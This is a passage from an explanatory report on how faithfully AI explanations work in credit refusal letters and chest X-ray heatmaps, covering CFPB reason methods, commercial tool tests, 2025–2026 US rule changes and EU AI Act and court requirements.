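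This argument is convincing about which profile is best, but the law doesn't require lenders to use that profile. The CFPB's other example method compares the applicant with all applicants, as in the second row of the table. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either example. Two lenders with the same model could therefore send the same applicant letters with different first reasons, and both could comply.

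### Who gets the blame for a joint effect

Shanklin and colleagues also leave open how to treat factors that matter only in combination. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. They contrast this with a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. The next table shows both kinds of model with the same penalty of 4.

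| Factor | Share in both models | Fall if only this factor improves, penalty needs both | Fall if only this factor improves, penalty needs either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries whether the penalty requires both a bad credit history and bad use of credit, or only one of them. If it requires both, the letter is poor advice, because correcting either factor would help more than correcting anything listed. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. If one bad factor is enough for the penalty, the letter is more sensible, because correcting only one of the two would achieve nothing.

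Ranking factors by how much each would help alone isn't a full solution either. In the last column, it would give no weight to credit history or use of credit, although together they lowered the applicant's score by 4. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who ranks by shares has to justify this as a way to choose reasons, because the arithmetic is not a justification. The lender could at least calculate both rankings. The Wells Fargo procedure already runs the model with each factor changed alone, so comparing the rankings would require no extra model runs and would reveal the joint effect.

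They also show that the procedure ranks possible letters in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation does. This helps show what the procedure assumes, but a lender shouldn't use that score to check its letters, because the procedure's own letter always gets the best score of any letter of the same length.

### Tests of commercial tools

Lenders can also buy software that selects the reasons. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), the research organisation FinRegLab, with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested tools from seven companies. They assessed fidelity, consistency (whether different tools identify the same features) and usability (whether the output helps a lender meet its legal duties). The results varied between tools and tasks, and no tool was best at everything.

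A natural way to test the fidelity of refusal letters is to change the features a tool names and measure how much the predicted risk changes. In the example with the joint penalty, improving late payments and inquiries lowers the log-odds by 5.5. Improving credit history and late payments lowers them by 7 if the penalty applies only when both factors are present, but by only 3 if it applies when either is present. The Wells Fargo procedure would produce the same letter for both models, so it would do badly on this test with one and well with the other. Shanklin and colleagues note that FinRegLab used different criteria from theirs, so a tool's good result in 2023 doesn't show that its letters would rank highly by the shares.

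### US rules after 2025 and 2026

The duty to give accurate reasons remains in force, but the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on how the rules apply to AI. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* includes two circulars about refusal letters that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The 2022 circular had confirmed that the duty applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms, and the 2023 circular covered the proper use of the sample forms for these letters.

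The CFPB changed the regulation in 2026. Its *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the bureau removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule kept the notification requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

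At least two groups of organisations have sued. Fair housing groups filed the first case in Washington on 27 May (National Law Review, *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Rollback*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Both lawsuits dispute the three changes above, but not the duty to give reasons. The amended rule was still in force in early November (Legal 500, *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments*, 2026).

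Credit refusal letters have never been good evidence of a policy's effect on a group, because each letter covers one person. They are more relevant to intentional discrimination, which remains illegal. But an accurate letter may name only a factor that stands in for a protected characteristic, so checking the letters' accuracy is not enough to detect discrimination.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

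Hospitals have no comparable rule for what a heatmap must show. Babakov and colleagues found no generally established way to evaluate explanations in medicine either. The studies in their survey concentrated on usefulness, clinical relevance and how well clinicians performed with the AI, and neglected other properties. Some of the questions put to clinicians were about correctness and completeness, which nobody can judge from a heatmap alone.

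Measuring how well a heatmap matches radiologists' outlines of the abnormality looks more objective. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven heatmap methods this way on ten conditions. Other radiologists outlined the abnormalities in the same X-rays, which showed how closely experts agree with each other. GradCAM generally did best, but all seven methods matched the original outlines less well than the other radiologists did. The gap was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

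The models were convolutional networks, so these results may not apply to current medical AI. But measuring faithfulness by comparing a heatmap with a radiologist's outline has the same problem whatever the model. One common score for this comparison is intersection over union, the area inside both the heatmap's marked region and the radiologist's outline, divided by the area inside at least one of them.

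| What the model relies on | What the heatmap marks | Score | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole abnormality | The whole abnormality | 1 | Yes |
| 20 pixels along its edge | Those 20 pixels | 0.2 | Yes |
| A hospital's tag in the corner | The tag | 0 | Yes |
| A hospital's tag in the corner | The whole abnormality | 1 | No |

The three faithful heatmaps have scores from 0 to 1, and the unfaithful one has a perfect score. The model in the second row may be working well. For example, it might detect an enlarged heart from only part of the heart's border, while a radiologist would outline the entire heart. The level of agreement between radiologists is therefore a sensible target for a program that draws outlines, but a faithful heatmap need not reach it.

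If other tests have shown that the heatmaps are faithful, the score helps measure competence by showing whether the model relies on the same area as an expert. Without such tests, a high score shows only that the heatmap is plausible. Saporta and colleagues also found that GradCAM matched the outlines better when the model was more confident. This may be because confident models rely on the right area more often, or because obvious abnormalities are easier both to detect and to mark, but the overlap alone doesn't show which.

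A clinician needs to know that the heatmap is faithful to the model and that the area it marks is medically relevant. Researchers can test faithfulness with planted tags or by covering the marked area, and relevance by comparing the heatmap with the radiologist's outline. Even if both results are good, they still need to test whether clinicians make better decisions. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians largely followed a biased model even though its heatmaps showed its fault.

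### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness or is part of a medical device that needs independent approval. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The systems' instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps explain the output.

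Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers credit scoring but not most diagnostic devices, so a refused borrower can use it, but a patient with an AI-assisted diagnosis usually can't.

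Article 13 doesn't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Whether Article 86 applies yet is less clear. It is in a different chapter of the Act, which generally applies from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed part.

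European borrowers already have some rights under data protection law. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case, C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

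The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation is fairly easy to check. It also tells the person more than the US rules require, since "length of residence" can be a sufficient reason under those rules.

None of these laws prescribes a measure of explanation quality or a minimum score. The CFPB comes closest. It gives two example methods and accepts others that produce "substantially similar" results, but it doesn't define how to measure similarity. In the example with credit history and inquiries, the two approved methods give different results. A high faithfulness score may be useful evidence for a lender or hospital, but the lender or hospital still has to show that the score measures what the law requires.

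### Applicants, clinicians and developers

A developer can check an explanation much more thoroughly than an applicant or a clinician. If a heatmap suggests that a model relies on hospital tags, the developer can remove the tags, run the model on thousands of images and retrain it. A wrong explanation may waste time or lead to the wrong repair, but further tests can expose the mistake. A credit applicant gets one letter and usually can't run the model at all, so someone else has to check the letter's accuracy beforehand.

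The table compares what explanations need in credit and in medicine. An explanation's score can carry over from one use to another if the model, the claim and the altered inputs are the same, for example when a developer and an auditor both ask whether a credit model needed a particular feature. All three usually differ between an explanation in a credit refusal letter and one for a chest X-ray.

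| | Credit applicant | Clinician | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did the lender refuse me, and what could I correct? | Does this diagnosis rest on medical evidence, and should I accept it? | What caused this error, and will it happen again? |
| Claim the explanation makes | These factors did most to keep the application below the approval standard. | The model relied on this area of the scan. | The model relies on this feature, here and in similar cases. |
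| Fitting test | Replace the named factors with values from people who barely qualified, separately and together, and check that the reasons come from the stage that led to the refusal. | Test faithfulness with planted cues or covered areas, then test clinicians' decisions on cases that include wrong outputs. | Change the suspected feature in many inputs, repair the model and check whether the errors disappear. |
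| What a good score says about the other settings | The method found factors that mattered for a credit decision. This is no evidence that it can find the relevant part of a scan or the cause of a fault. | Better diagnoses show that the heatmaps helped these clinicians. They don't show that a refusal letter is accurate or that a developer would find the fault. | The explanation identified a real cause of errors in this model. It may still be too technical for a clinician, or name a factor that wasn't a principal reason for a particular refusal. |
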